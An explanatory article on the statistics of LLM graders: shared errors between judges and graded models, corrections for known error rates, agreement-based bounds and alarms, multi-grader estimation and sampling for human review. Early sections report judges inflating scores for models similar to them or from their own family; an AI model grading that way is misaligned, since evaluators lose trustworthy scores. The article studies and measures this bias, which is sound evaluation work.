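Most LLM graders read an answer and its reasoning instead of only comparing it with their own. They may recognise a correct answer they wouldn't have found, or accept a wrong one because it is well argued. Krumdick and colleagues, who found that graders agree less with people on questions they can't answer themselves, also tested whether a reference answer helps. These are the kappas between grader and human verdicts on questions the grader had answered wrongly:

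| Reference given to the grader | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.67 | 0.72 |

When a grader shares a mistake with the model it grades, its own answer helps little as a reference because that answer is also wrong. A good reference can matter more than a strong grader. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely when given human references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

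Reference answers written by a model can also bring its mistakes into a benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. A grader that relies on this reference will reject correct solutions and pass any that repeat GPT-4's error.

### Do graders favour models that err as they do?

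Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 graded models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

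The scores each judge gave the models correlated with the models' similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. This correlation alone proves little, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly scores and similarity are related when accuracy is held fixed. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. In a regression that also controlled for accuracy, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with a score 4.1 to 11.5 points higher, depending on the judge.

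The control for accuracy uses multiple-choice accuracy, but the judges graded free-text answers, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well in free text. Five of the nine judges belong to those two families, so some of their apparent favouritism may have been deserved. This explanation is less likely for the Llama and Mistral judges, which showed the same pattern.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked more directly at the approval of wrong answers. For pairs among 18 models, they measured how much more often both failed than each question's difficulty predicted, giving more weight to failures on easy questions. Judges that shared more failures with a model were more inclined to endorse its wrong answers. The correlation was 0.51 on a separate set of MMLU-Pro questions and 0.44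 on MATH-500. The difficulty estimates came from the other 16 models, so the measure may miss misconceptions that the pair shares with those models.

Favouritism also appears when judges choose between two responses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare responses from every pair of those families, in both orders. No judge saw its own output. Testing whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others confuses favouritism with quality. By that test, Qwen's judge favoured its family by 16 points and Yi's showed no favouritism, largely because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

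Awuni and colleagues instead kept the graded family fixed and changed the judge. The figures are the average share of support each family received, with ties counted as half:

| Graded family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with its own judge. Judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, so shared mistakes may not be the main reason for the effect.

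### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A grader passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false accept rate

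Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false accept rate) / (1 − false accept rate − false reject rate)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overrates every model that is less than 75% accurate and underrates every model above that. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% would score 60% and 66%. A grader can therefore overrate weak models and underrate strong ones even when its error rates are the same for every model.

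Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They estimated GPT-4.1-mini's error rates from a tenth of the human votes, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on the rest. The average bias fell close to zero for all six models they examined, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction still works if the share of right answers changes between the labelled sample and the test, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. If those rates were the same for every model, an evaluator could label one model's answers, estimate the rates once and apply them to all the others. But a grader that shares a model's mistakes accepts more of that model's wrong answers, so rates estimated on one model may not hold for another.

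### When error rates differ between the models compared

Suppose A grades two models by matching, B from the correlated table and C from the complementary one. Both are 75% accurate.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| A's false accept rate | 36% | 4.8% |
| A's false reject rate | 6.7% | 24% |
| Measured accuracy | 79% | 58.2% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 75% | 75% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 75% | 38.7% |

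Using B's error rates for both models makes C's score worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the false gap between the models grows from 20.8 to 36.3 points. When both corrections use the same rates, the false accept rate cancels out of the difference:

corrected difference = measured difference / J

J is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, so a shared correction always enlarges the measured difference without changing its direction. If the grader has put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

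*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of a grader sharing mistakes with a model it graded. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, seeing each model's reasoning but not its final choice. Fiedler used a third of the 717 questions to estimate error rates and the rest to test the corrections.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
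|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| False accept rate | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| False reject rate | 25.4% | 1.2% | |
| Measured accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Separate corrections avoided this false result but were too imprecise to be useful, with an interval for the difference from −64 to +53 points. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so dividing by it greatly magnified any error in the estimated rates.

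A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's, so family favouritism doesn't explain this case. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the judges assessed the reasoning while the key recorded only whether the final choice was right.

The problem was milder on the mathematics questions. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The difference in J between the models was small enough to be due to chance. Finding no clear difference in J therefore doesn't make a shared correction safe, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

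### The human labels each comparison needs

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of grader and graded model on questions with known answers. To do this, evaluators can draw a random sample of each graded model's answers and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts. The same labels can be used to calibrate any number of graders by running each one on the labelled answers, but a new graded model needs new labels.

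Lee and colleagues suggest that if a grader's errors depend on a visible feature of an answer, such as its length, evaluators can correct for those errors separately in short and long answers. This may reduce the problem, but it wouldn't remove a bias from shared misconceptions, which can occur in answers of any length.

The number of labels needed depends on the grader. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. The grader in that example accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. For the same grader and a model that is really 75% accurate, their formula gives a margin of about 8 points either way, assuming 200 labels split evenly between right and wrong answers and an unlimited number of graded answers. Estimating the difference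 between two such models to within 5 points would take about 1,100 labels for each model.

People could also label 200 random answers and count how many are right, which would give a margin of about 6 points. Using the grader makes the estimate less precise here because its error rates are uncertain. When half of a model's answers are right, a grader has to be at least 85% accurate on both right and wrong answers before the correction beats counting the human labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena reached that accuracy, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

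A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on the labelled answers + λ × (grader's score on the other answers − grader's score on the labelled answers)

When the grader can barely tell right from wrong, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's tests, a version of this method with separate labels for each model was the most reliable. On the mathematics questions, it estimated a difference of −0.9 points, close to the true +0.3. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Because the grader was so weak, most of that error probably came from which questions happened to be in the labelled sample.

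Labelling both models' answers to the same questions makes a comparison more precise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows the benefit in a comparison of prompts instead of models. An automatic scorer marked whether models made false claims about invented films, cities and scientists, and another LLM supplied the reference labels. The scorer agreed with those labels on 92.4% of a balanced sample, but still overstated the effect of one prompt by 7 points.

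For a second prompt, the scorer measured an effect of 11.3 points. Correcting this with 48 labels per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Directly comparing the reference labels on 300 matched cases gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The 48 labels per prompt were enough to show that the scorer was mostly accurate, but far too few to correct the comparison.

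## What agreement shows without an answer key

Without an answer key, nobody can fill in a joint correctness table. The only data available is a table of verdicts, which counts the solutions that both graders passed, that both rejected, and that only one passed.

On yes-or-no items, the rate at which two graders disagree sets a minimum on their combined error rate, even without an answer key. As the joint correctness table shows, their two error rates add up to the disagreement rate plus twice the both-wrong rate. The both-wrong rate is unknown, but it can't be negative. So if the graders disagree on a share d of the items, their error rates add up to at least d, and at least one of them is wrong on d/2 or more of the items.

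The more errors the graders share, the further this lower bound falls below the true error rate. In the 200-item example, the complementary pair disagrees on 41% of solutions, so one grader must be wrong on at least 20.5%. B is in fact wrong on 25%. The correlated pair has the same accuracies but disagrees on only 15%, so the bound is only 7.5%.

If two graders disagree on a fraction d of items, their error rates can't differ by more than d. High agreement therefore shows that they are about equally accurate, but not that their grades are correct.

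The bound is slightly higher for two classifiers from separate runs of the same training procedure. Madani, Pennock and Flake show in *Co-Validation* that such classifiers have an average error rate of at least (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2, which is 8.2% when d is 15%. They warn that the true error can be far higher if the classifiers make frequent, correlated mistakes. For example, a procedure whose classifiers always gave the same answer would show no disagreement, however often that answer was wrong. In the paper's tests with randomly chosen training examples, an error estimate based on disagreement was too low on every dataset.

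The disagreement rate sometimes matches the error rate. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) reports this for pairs of classifiers trained on the same data with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. With two possible labels, a match would mean that each classifier shares half its errors with the other. But this is an observed pattern, and it may not hold for LLM graders. The correlated pair would not fit it, because their 15% disagreement rate is lower than their error rates of 20% and 25%.

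### Alarms that need no answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to an alarm for LLM judges. The user sets a minimum standard, for example that each grader must be right on at least 80% of the sound solutions and 80% of the flawed ones. A program then checks, for every possible number of sound solutions, whether both graders could meet the standard given how many solutions each passed. If no possible number lets both meet it, at least one grader falls short.

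In the science set of *FindTheFlaws*, for example, the published rates imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 80 of the 382 solutions and GPT-4o rejected about 208. If those 80 include at least 80% of the sound solutions, there are at most 100 sound solutions. If the 208 include at least 80% of the flawed ones, there are at most 260 flawed solutions. That gives a total of at most 360 solutions, but the set has 382, so the two graders can't both meet the standard. This argument doesn't use the answer key. According to the key, neither grader met the standard.

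With yes-or-no verdicts, the alarm sounds whenever the required accuracy is higher than 100% minus the difference between the graders' pass rates. Here that threshold is about 75%. The alarm would never sound for two graders with the same pass rate.

Corrada-Emmanuel's example has 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. GPT-4 preferred the first response 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. A vote among the benchmark's creators gave 5, 10 and 10. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any required accuracy above 46% sets off the alarm, but that threshold looks too low. If the answer key had 6 wins for the first response, 15 for the second and 4 ties, both graders could have produced their totals while being right on at least two-thirds of each kind of item. The totals therefore rule out only a required accuracy above two-thirds. Judged against human experts, GPT-4 was right on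 about 14% of the ties, so the alarm can detect a problem without measuring its severity.

Comparing the verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing the totals. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of two judges with identical totals that disagree on every item. The paper's alarm can't identify which judge is at fault or detect a mistake that both make. It also assumes that the items have correct answers. If they don't, the alarm may indicate a bad test rather than a bad judge.

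### More unknowns than numbers

An alarm only rules out some combinations of error rates. Estimating the actual rates is harder, because a table of two graders' verdicts contains too little information. Its four counts add up to a known total, so only three are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the share of solutions that are sound (the prevalence, in medical terms), and a false accept rate and a false reject rate for each grader.

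Suppose two graders judge 100 solutions. Both pass 41, both reject 41, and each passes 9 that the other rejects. One would expect these counts if half the solutions were sound and each grader erred independently on 10% of all 100. One would also expect them if one grader were perfect and the other erred on 18%, or even if both erred independently on 90%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive diagnosis. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the free numbers for various study designs. Here are four of them, with graders in place of tests:

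| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, one set of items | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders, one set | 15 | 9 |
| Two graders, two sets with different prevalence | 6 | 6 |

All these counts assume that the graders' verdicts are independent within the sound solutions and within the flawed ones. Without that assumption, there are seven unknowns with two graders and 15 with three. The unknowns outnumber the free numbers however many graders are added, because each new grader adds more possible correlations than free numbers.

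### A third grader

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each grader's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. The calculation starts from provisional labels, such as the majority verdict on each item. It estimates each grader's error rates against those labels, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be sound, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

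A simple case shows why a third grader helps. If each grader errs equally often on sound and flawed work, and the errors are independent, then for any two graders:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so the 82% agreement in the last example fits error rates of 10% and 10% or of 0% and 18%. Three graders form three pairs, which gives three equations with three unknowns. If all three pairs agree on 82% of items, each grader must err on 10%. If one of them were perfect, the other two would agree on only about 70%. (The equations also allow all three to err on 90%, so one has to assume that the graders are better than chance.)

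Lenient or strict graders err at different rates on sound and flawed work, so the two rates need to be estimated separately. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, shows that one earlier method erred by multiplying the graders' overall error rates instead. Two lenient graders share more errors than that product predicts, even if their errors on flawed solutions are independent.

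If the graders' errors are correlated, the method underestimates their error rates, because it counts agreement on wrong verdicts as evidence of accuracy. Suppose three graders each err on 20% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, and each pair's errors have a phi of 0.39, the average in the nine-judge panel. Each pair then agrees on about 80% of items, compared with 68% if their errors were independent, and the equations give an error rate of 11% instead of 20%.

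The result is worse for a grader whose errors are independent of the others'. If A and B have a phi of 0.5 and C's errors are unrelated to theirs, the equations give:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated error rate | 9% | 9% | 28% |

The three graders are equally good, but C appears to be the worst because it doesn't repeat the mistakes A and B share. Someone who used these estimates to choose a panel would drop C, the only grader that could expose those mistakes.

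Walter and Irwig describe a case where this may have happened. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The second reader's estimated false positive and false negative rates were 3.5% and 36%, compared with about 1% and 24% for the other two. The second reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the findings are also consistent with correlated errors by the other two. The data can't show which explanation is right, because three readers give seven free numbers and the method uses all of them to make its estimates. A fourth reader would leave six spare numbers for testing the independence assumption, though such a test may miss correlations.

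The method has done poorly with LLM judges, whose errors are often correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that it was less accurate than a simple majority vote on the nine-judge panel's main dataset. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate a ceiling on shared errors, since two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the actual rate of shared false accepts exceeded the estimated ceiling for 51 of 78 model pairs. *AGORA* (2026), a newer method that weights judges by their estimated reliability, comes with a warning that its results inherit any bias that all the judges share.

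### A second set of items

Two graders can be enough to estimate error rates without an answer key if they judge two sets of items with different shares of sound work. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked this out for two medical tests given to two populations. Each population gives three free numbers, six in total. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

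Their example compares the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% from an earlier study of patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

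The method depends on two assumptions that LLM graders may not meet. One is conditional independence, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two language models reading the same argument are much more alike. Suppose two graders each err on 20% of items, with a phi of 0.5 between their errors, and sound work makes up 80% of one set and 20% of the other. The method then estimates both error rates at 9%. It also reproduces all six observed numbers exactly, so the fit would not reveal the mistake.

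The other assumption is that a grader's error rates stay the same from one set to the next. An evaluator could get two sets with different shares of correct answers by using a strong model and a weak one, but the grader's error rates may differ between the two models' answers. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25.4% of one model's correct answers and 1.2% of another's.

### Asking about the opposite claim

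Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without assuming independence, that two models share some errors. Each item is a pair of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, like the earlier example of "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. If both models accept both claims, each has contradicted itself, and they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum for the rate of shared false accepts.

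In their worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The floor on shared errors is therefore 6%, which anyone can calculate without knowing which claims are true. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Without a key, that model's verdicts look the same as a correct pair with the claims swapped.

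No comparable method puts a useful upper limit on shared errors. Suppose the two models have one accepted claim in common in 84 of the 100 pairs, and two in another 6. Without a key, the one shared claim could be the false one in all 84 pairs, so the verdicts are compatible with anything from 6 to 90 shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range from the verdicts alone without assuming something about which claims are true.

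They tested the floor on RTE, BoolQ and IMDB, after adjusting the models' thresholds to remove most of their bias towards yes. When a typical pair of models both accepted the same claim from a pair of claims, that claim was false 8% to 37% of the time, depending on the dataset. The floor could certify an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

The floor is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from probes trained on both claims in each pair, the floor equalled between 5% and 39% of the number of shared errors on these three datasets. Two models that always gave consistent answers would have a floor of zero, however many errors they shared.

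To use this with graders, one could ask separately whether a solution is correct and whether it contains an error. If two graders each answer yes to both questions, they have made a shared mistake. But two lenient graders that overlook the same error would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, which is consistent, so the test would miss their mistake. The questions also have to be true opposites. If a solution has the right result but skips a step, a grader could reasonably answer yes to both, so those answers would no longer prove a shared error.

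### Consistent answers that are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often agreement is wrong, mainly when one model gives the same answer repeatedly. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. They asked each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers.

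GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was that consistent in only 62% of the runs on the same questions, and it was wrong in 36% of those runs. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency made its answers look more trustworthy without making them more likely to be right.

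Agreement was some evidence of correctness. More consistent answers were more often correct in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of 48 questions. These models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

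Repeating a question to one model can't reveal a mistake that the model always makes, so agreement between models from different companies ought to be better evidence. Ding tested this on only 46 GPQA questions, which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, or 67%, compared with the 31% expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the count was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

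GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Ten shared wrong answers would then be roughly 34% to 45% of the answers GPT-4.1 and Haiku agreed on. That error rate is hardly better than when GPT-4.1 agrees with itself, though the numbers are very small and some of the answer keys may be wrong. On one question, all four models chose D and the key was B.

### Choosing what to check by hand

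Disagreement is still a good way to choose items for human review. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one grader is wrong in every disagreement, so each review finds an error. In the correlated 200-item table, a person who checks the 30 disagreements will find 10 errors by A and 20 by B.

It would be a mistake to treat the graders' matching verdicts on the remaining 170 solutions as correct. A would then appear to be right on 190 of the 200 solutions, or 95%, when its true accuracy is 80%. B would appear to be 90% accurate instead of 75%. Both figures are 15 points too high because both graders are wrong on the same 15% of solutions. For the complementary pair, the figures would be only 2 points too high.

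In medical testing, rechecking only the disagreements is called discrepant resolution. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, written for manufacturers, emphasizes the problems with this practice.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this idea to Meier (1998) and proposes a way to estimate the error rates from such a sample without assuming conditional independence. When the reviewer's labels are reliable, the main calculation is simple:

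both-wrong rate = agreement rate × share of sampled agreements that are wrong

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of the correlated pair's 170 agreements and finds 9 wrong, or 18%. At that rate, about 31 of the 170 would be shared failures. Adding the 10 errors by A that the disagreements exposed gives an estimate of 41 errors by A, close to the true 40. The reviewer has read 80 solutions instead of 200: the 50 sampled agreements and the 30 disagreements.

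The sample should include both solutions that both graders passed and solutions that both rejected, with a separate count for each group. On the medical set in *FindTheFlaws*, every solution that both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o rejected was flawed, so reviewing those would have found no grading errors. But 42% to 58% of the solutions that both passed were flawed. Here too, reviewers should label the items without seeing the graders' verdicts.

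A random sample is an inefficient way to find shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the 10% with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall. A reviewer could start with those low-confidence claims, but can't use them to estimate the overall rate of shared errors, because they are false more often than average. That estimate requires a random sample, which is also the only part of the review that can find errors both graders made with confidence.

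## Sampling error, tests and faulty counts

Shared failures, the items both graders get wrong, are usually among the smallest counts in a joint correctness table, but they matter most. A test of several hundred items may produce only 20 or 30 shared failures, so a few unreadable answers or an unlucky choice of items can change the conclusion. The data need checking before a confidence interval is calculated, because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for wrong marks.

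### Missing and misread answers

A model's missing answers are rarely a random sample. In the programming set of *FindTheFlaws*, three of the five models graded all 316 correct programs and all 317 flawed ones. Recchia and colleagues had readable verdicts from GPT-4o on 314 of the correct programs but only 299 of the flawed ones. GPT-4o caught 57.9% of the flawed programs it graded. Counting the 18 missing verdicts on flawed programs as wrong would lower this to 54.6%, and counting them as right would raise it to 60.3%.

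Two models may be missing verdicts on different items, so a joint table may lose more items than either model's results do. On 1,054 sentences about Lojban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 92 missing verdicts and o3-mini has 23. Their joint table could have anywhere from 939 to 962 sentences, and the published totals are not enough to determine the exact number.

Ding counted unreadable answers as wrong, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* replaced each one with a random label. The replacement hardly matters there because only 28 verdicts were unreadable, 21 of them from Llama 4 Maverick. Counting missing answers as wrong can create a correlation if both models fail to answer the same items. Suppose A and B, in the independent version of the 200-item table, both run out of space on the same 10 long solutions, which they would otherwise have graded correctly. Counting these as errors raises phi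 from 0 to 0.13, while dropping them leaves it close to 0.

Dropping incomplete data can also distort the results. Chen counted only questions that every model had answered, and for the science questions also left out models with incomplete results. These included the newest reasoning models, because the budget ran out before they had finished. Adding them couldn't raise the all-wrong rate, which was already zero. But if one of them beat the best model in the pool, the possible gain from combining models would be smaller than the 15.4 points reported.

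Scoring faults are harder to notice than missing answers because every item still has a mark. Chen's first scoring program wrongly took the first answer letter in each reply. Its scores were off by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 5 points on average across models. Chen had kept the replies, so scoring them again required no new model runs.

A fault that affects one model at random makes its errors look less like other models' errors. If a program misread a quarter of B's correct verdicts in the correlated table, phi would fall from 0.58 to 0.38. A fault that rejects both models' correct answers, like a wrong answer key, raises phi. Anyone checking for both faults should therefore read the raw replies to items marked wrong for every model and to items marked wrong for only one.

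### Intervals for small counts

The all-wrong rate in mathematics was 5.2% (17 of 330 problems), and Chen's interval for it is 3.0% to 8.1%. The interval comes from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which works directly from the probabilities of each count. A sample of 330 would contain 17 or more such problems only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 3.0%, and 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.1%.

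The more familiar formula is an approximation:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of items)

The normal approximation for a 95% confidence interval works poorly for rare events. All the models failed the same 5 of the 63 programming problems. The approximation gives an interval of 1.3% to 14.6% for this rate, while the exact interval is 2.6% to 17.6%. None of the 130 science questions was failed by every model, so the approximation gives an interval of zero width, while the exact upper limit is 2.8%.

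Resampling also fails when the error count is zero. Llama 3.3 70B passed all 62 sound solutions in the medical set of *FindTheFlaws*. The published interval for that rate runs from 100% to 100% because every resample contains only passes. The exact interval starts at 94.2%, so Llama could wrongly reject up to 5.8% of sound solutions.

Phi and kappa depend on all four cells of the table, so the confidence interval formula for a single percentage doesn't apply. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates phi. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep both graders' marks for an item together, because drawing them separately would break the link between them and give a phi near zero.

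A standard large-sample formula gives a similar interval without resampling. For the correlated table, where phi is 0.58, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.71. For Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra on FinGREAT, with 27 shared errors in 483 passages, phi is estimated at 0.75, with an interval of about 0.64 to 0.87. Their errors clearly overlap, but we can't tell from these data whether they are more correlated than those of another pair with an estimate of 0.65.

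Klein and colleagues found similarly wide intervals for error consistency. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that earlier work had reported. When they reanalysed that work, which compared 52 image-recognition models with people, the gap remained, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On another benchmark, Brain-Score, any of the top ten models could have been the second best.

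When models are very accurate, some resamples contain no errors by one of them. Error consistency is then zero by definition, which lowers the whole distribution. Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Evaluators want good graders, so they often can't choose the accuracy, but they can add harder items to lower it.

An interval accounts only for variation in what the analyst resampled. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a range of 2.07 to 2.31 effective votes from resampling items. That range applies to those nine judges, and the figure for another nine could fall outside it.

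### Do the accuracies differ, or do the errors coincide?

In the correlated table, A is right on 160 items and B on 150. McNemar's test for a difference in accuracy uses only the 30 items on which exactly one grader is right, and leaves out the 170 on which both are right or both are wrong. A is right on 20 of the 30 and B on 10. If the graders were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one. Thirty coin tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.10, and by the usual 5% standard the difference could be luck.

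Whether the errors coincide is a separate question, and it needs all four cells. For this, the chi-squared test multiplies the number of items by phi squared, which here gives 200 × 0.333, or 66.7. With unrelated errors, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. (If any cell has an expected count below about 5, Fisher's exact test is safer.)

Either test can give a significant result when the other doesn't. In the second column below, the errors are independent but the graders' accuracies are 90% and 75%:

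| | Correlated, similar accuracy | Independent, different accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 135 |
| Only A right | 20 | 45 |
| Only B right | 10 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 5 |
| McNemar's test | p = 0.10 | p = 0.0001 |
| Test of association | p < 0.0001 | p = 1 |

A non-significant McNemar result doesn't show that two graders are interchangeable or that they fail on different items. The p-value for disagreements split 20–10 would be the same whether the graders agreed on 170 other items or 17,000.

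Correlated errors make it easier to compare accuracies. The five-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 2.7 points in the correlated table, compared with 4.2 points if their errors were independent, because much of the luck in the choice of items affects both graders equally. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that are each about 50% accurate on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. The difference between them must be about 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems, and about 8 points if the analyst accounts for it.

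Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models' marks is usually close to the variance of one model's marks. For two equally accurate models, the variance of the difference is 2 × (1 − phi) times the variance of one model's marks. Wang's finding therefore implies a phi of about 0.5 between typical models of similar accuracy, which agrees with the direct measurements of overlap.

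### What chance would produce

A significant test of association rules out only unrelated errors. Since differences in item difficulty alone can make errors coincide, a more useful test asks whether they coincide more than difficulty or some other known cause would produce. The analyst builds a null model, which keeps the known cause and removes any other link between the models, and compares the real overlap with what this model produces. Shuffling is the simplest way to do it:

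| What the null model keeps | How to shuffle | What an excess over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | One model's marks, across all items | Unrelated errors |
| Error rates on sound and flawed work | Separately among sound and flawed solutions | A shared lean towards one verdict |
| Error rates at each level of difficulty | Only among items of similar difficulty | Shared hard items, as far as the measure captures difficulty |
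| Each model's favourite wrong options | One model's wrong answers, among items both got wrong | A shared preference for an option letter |

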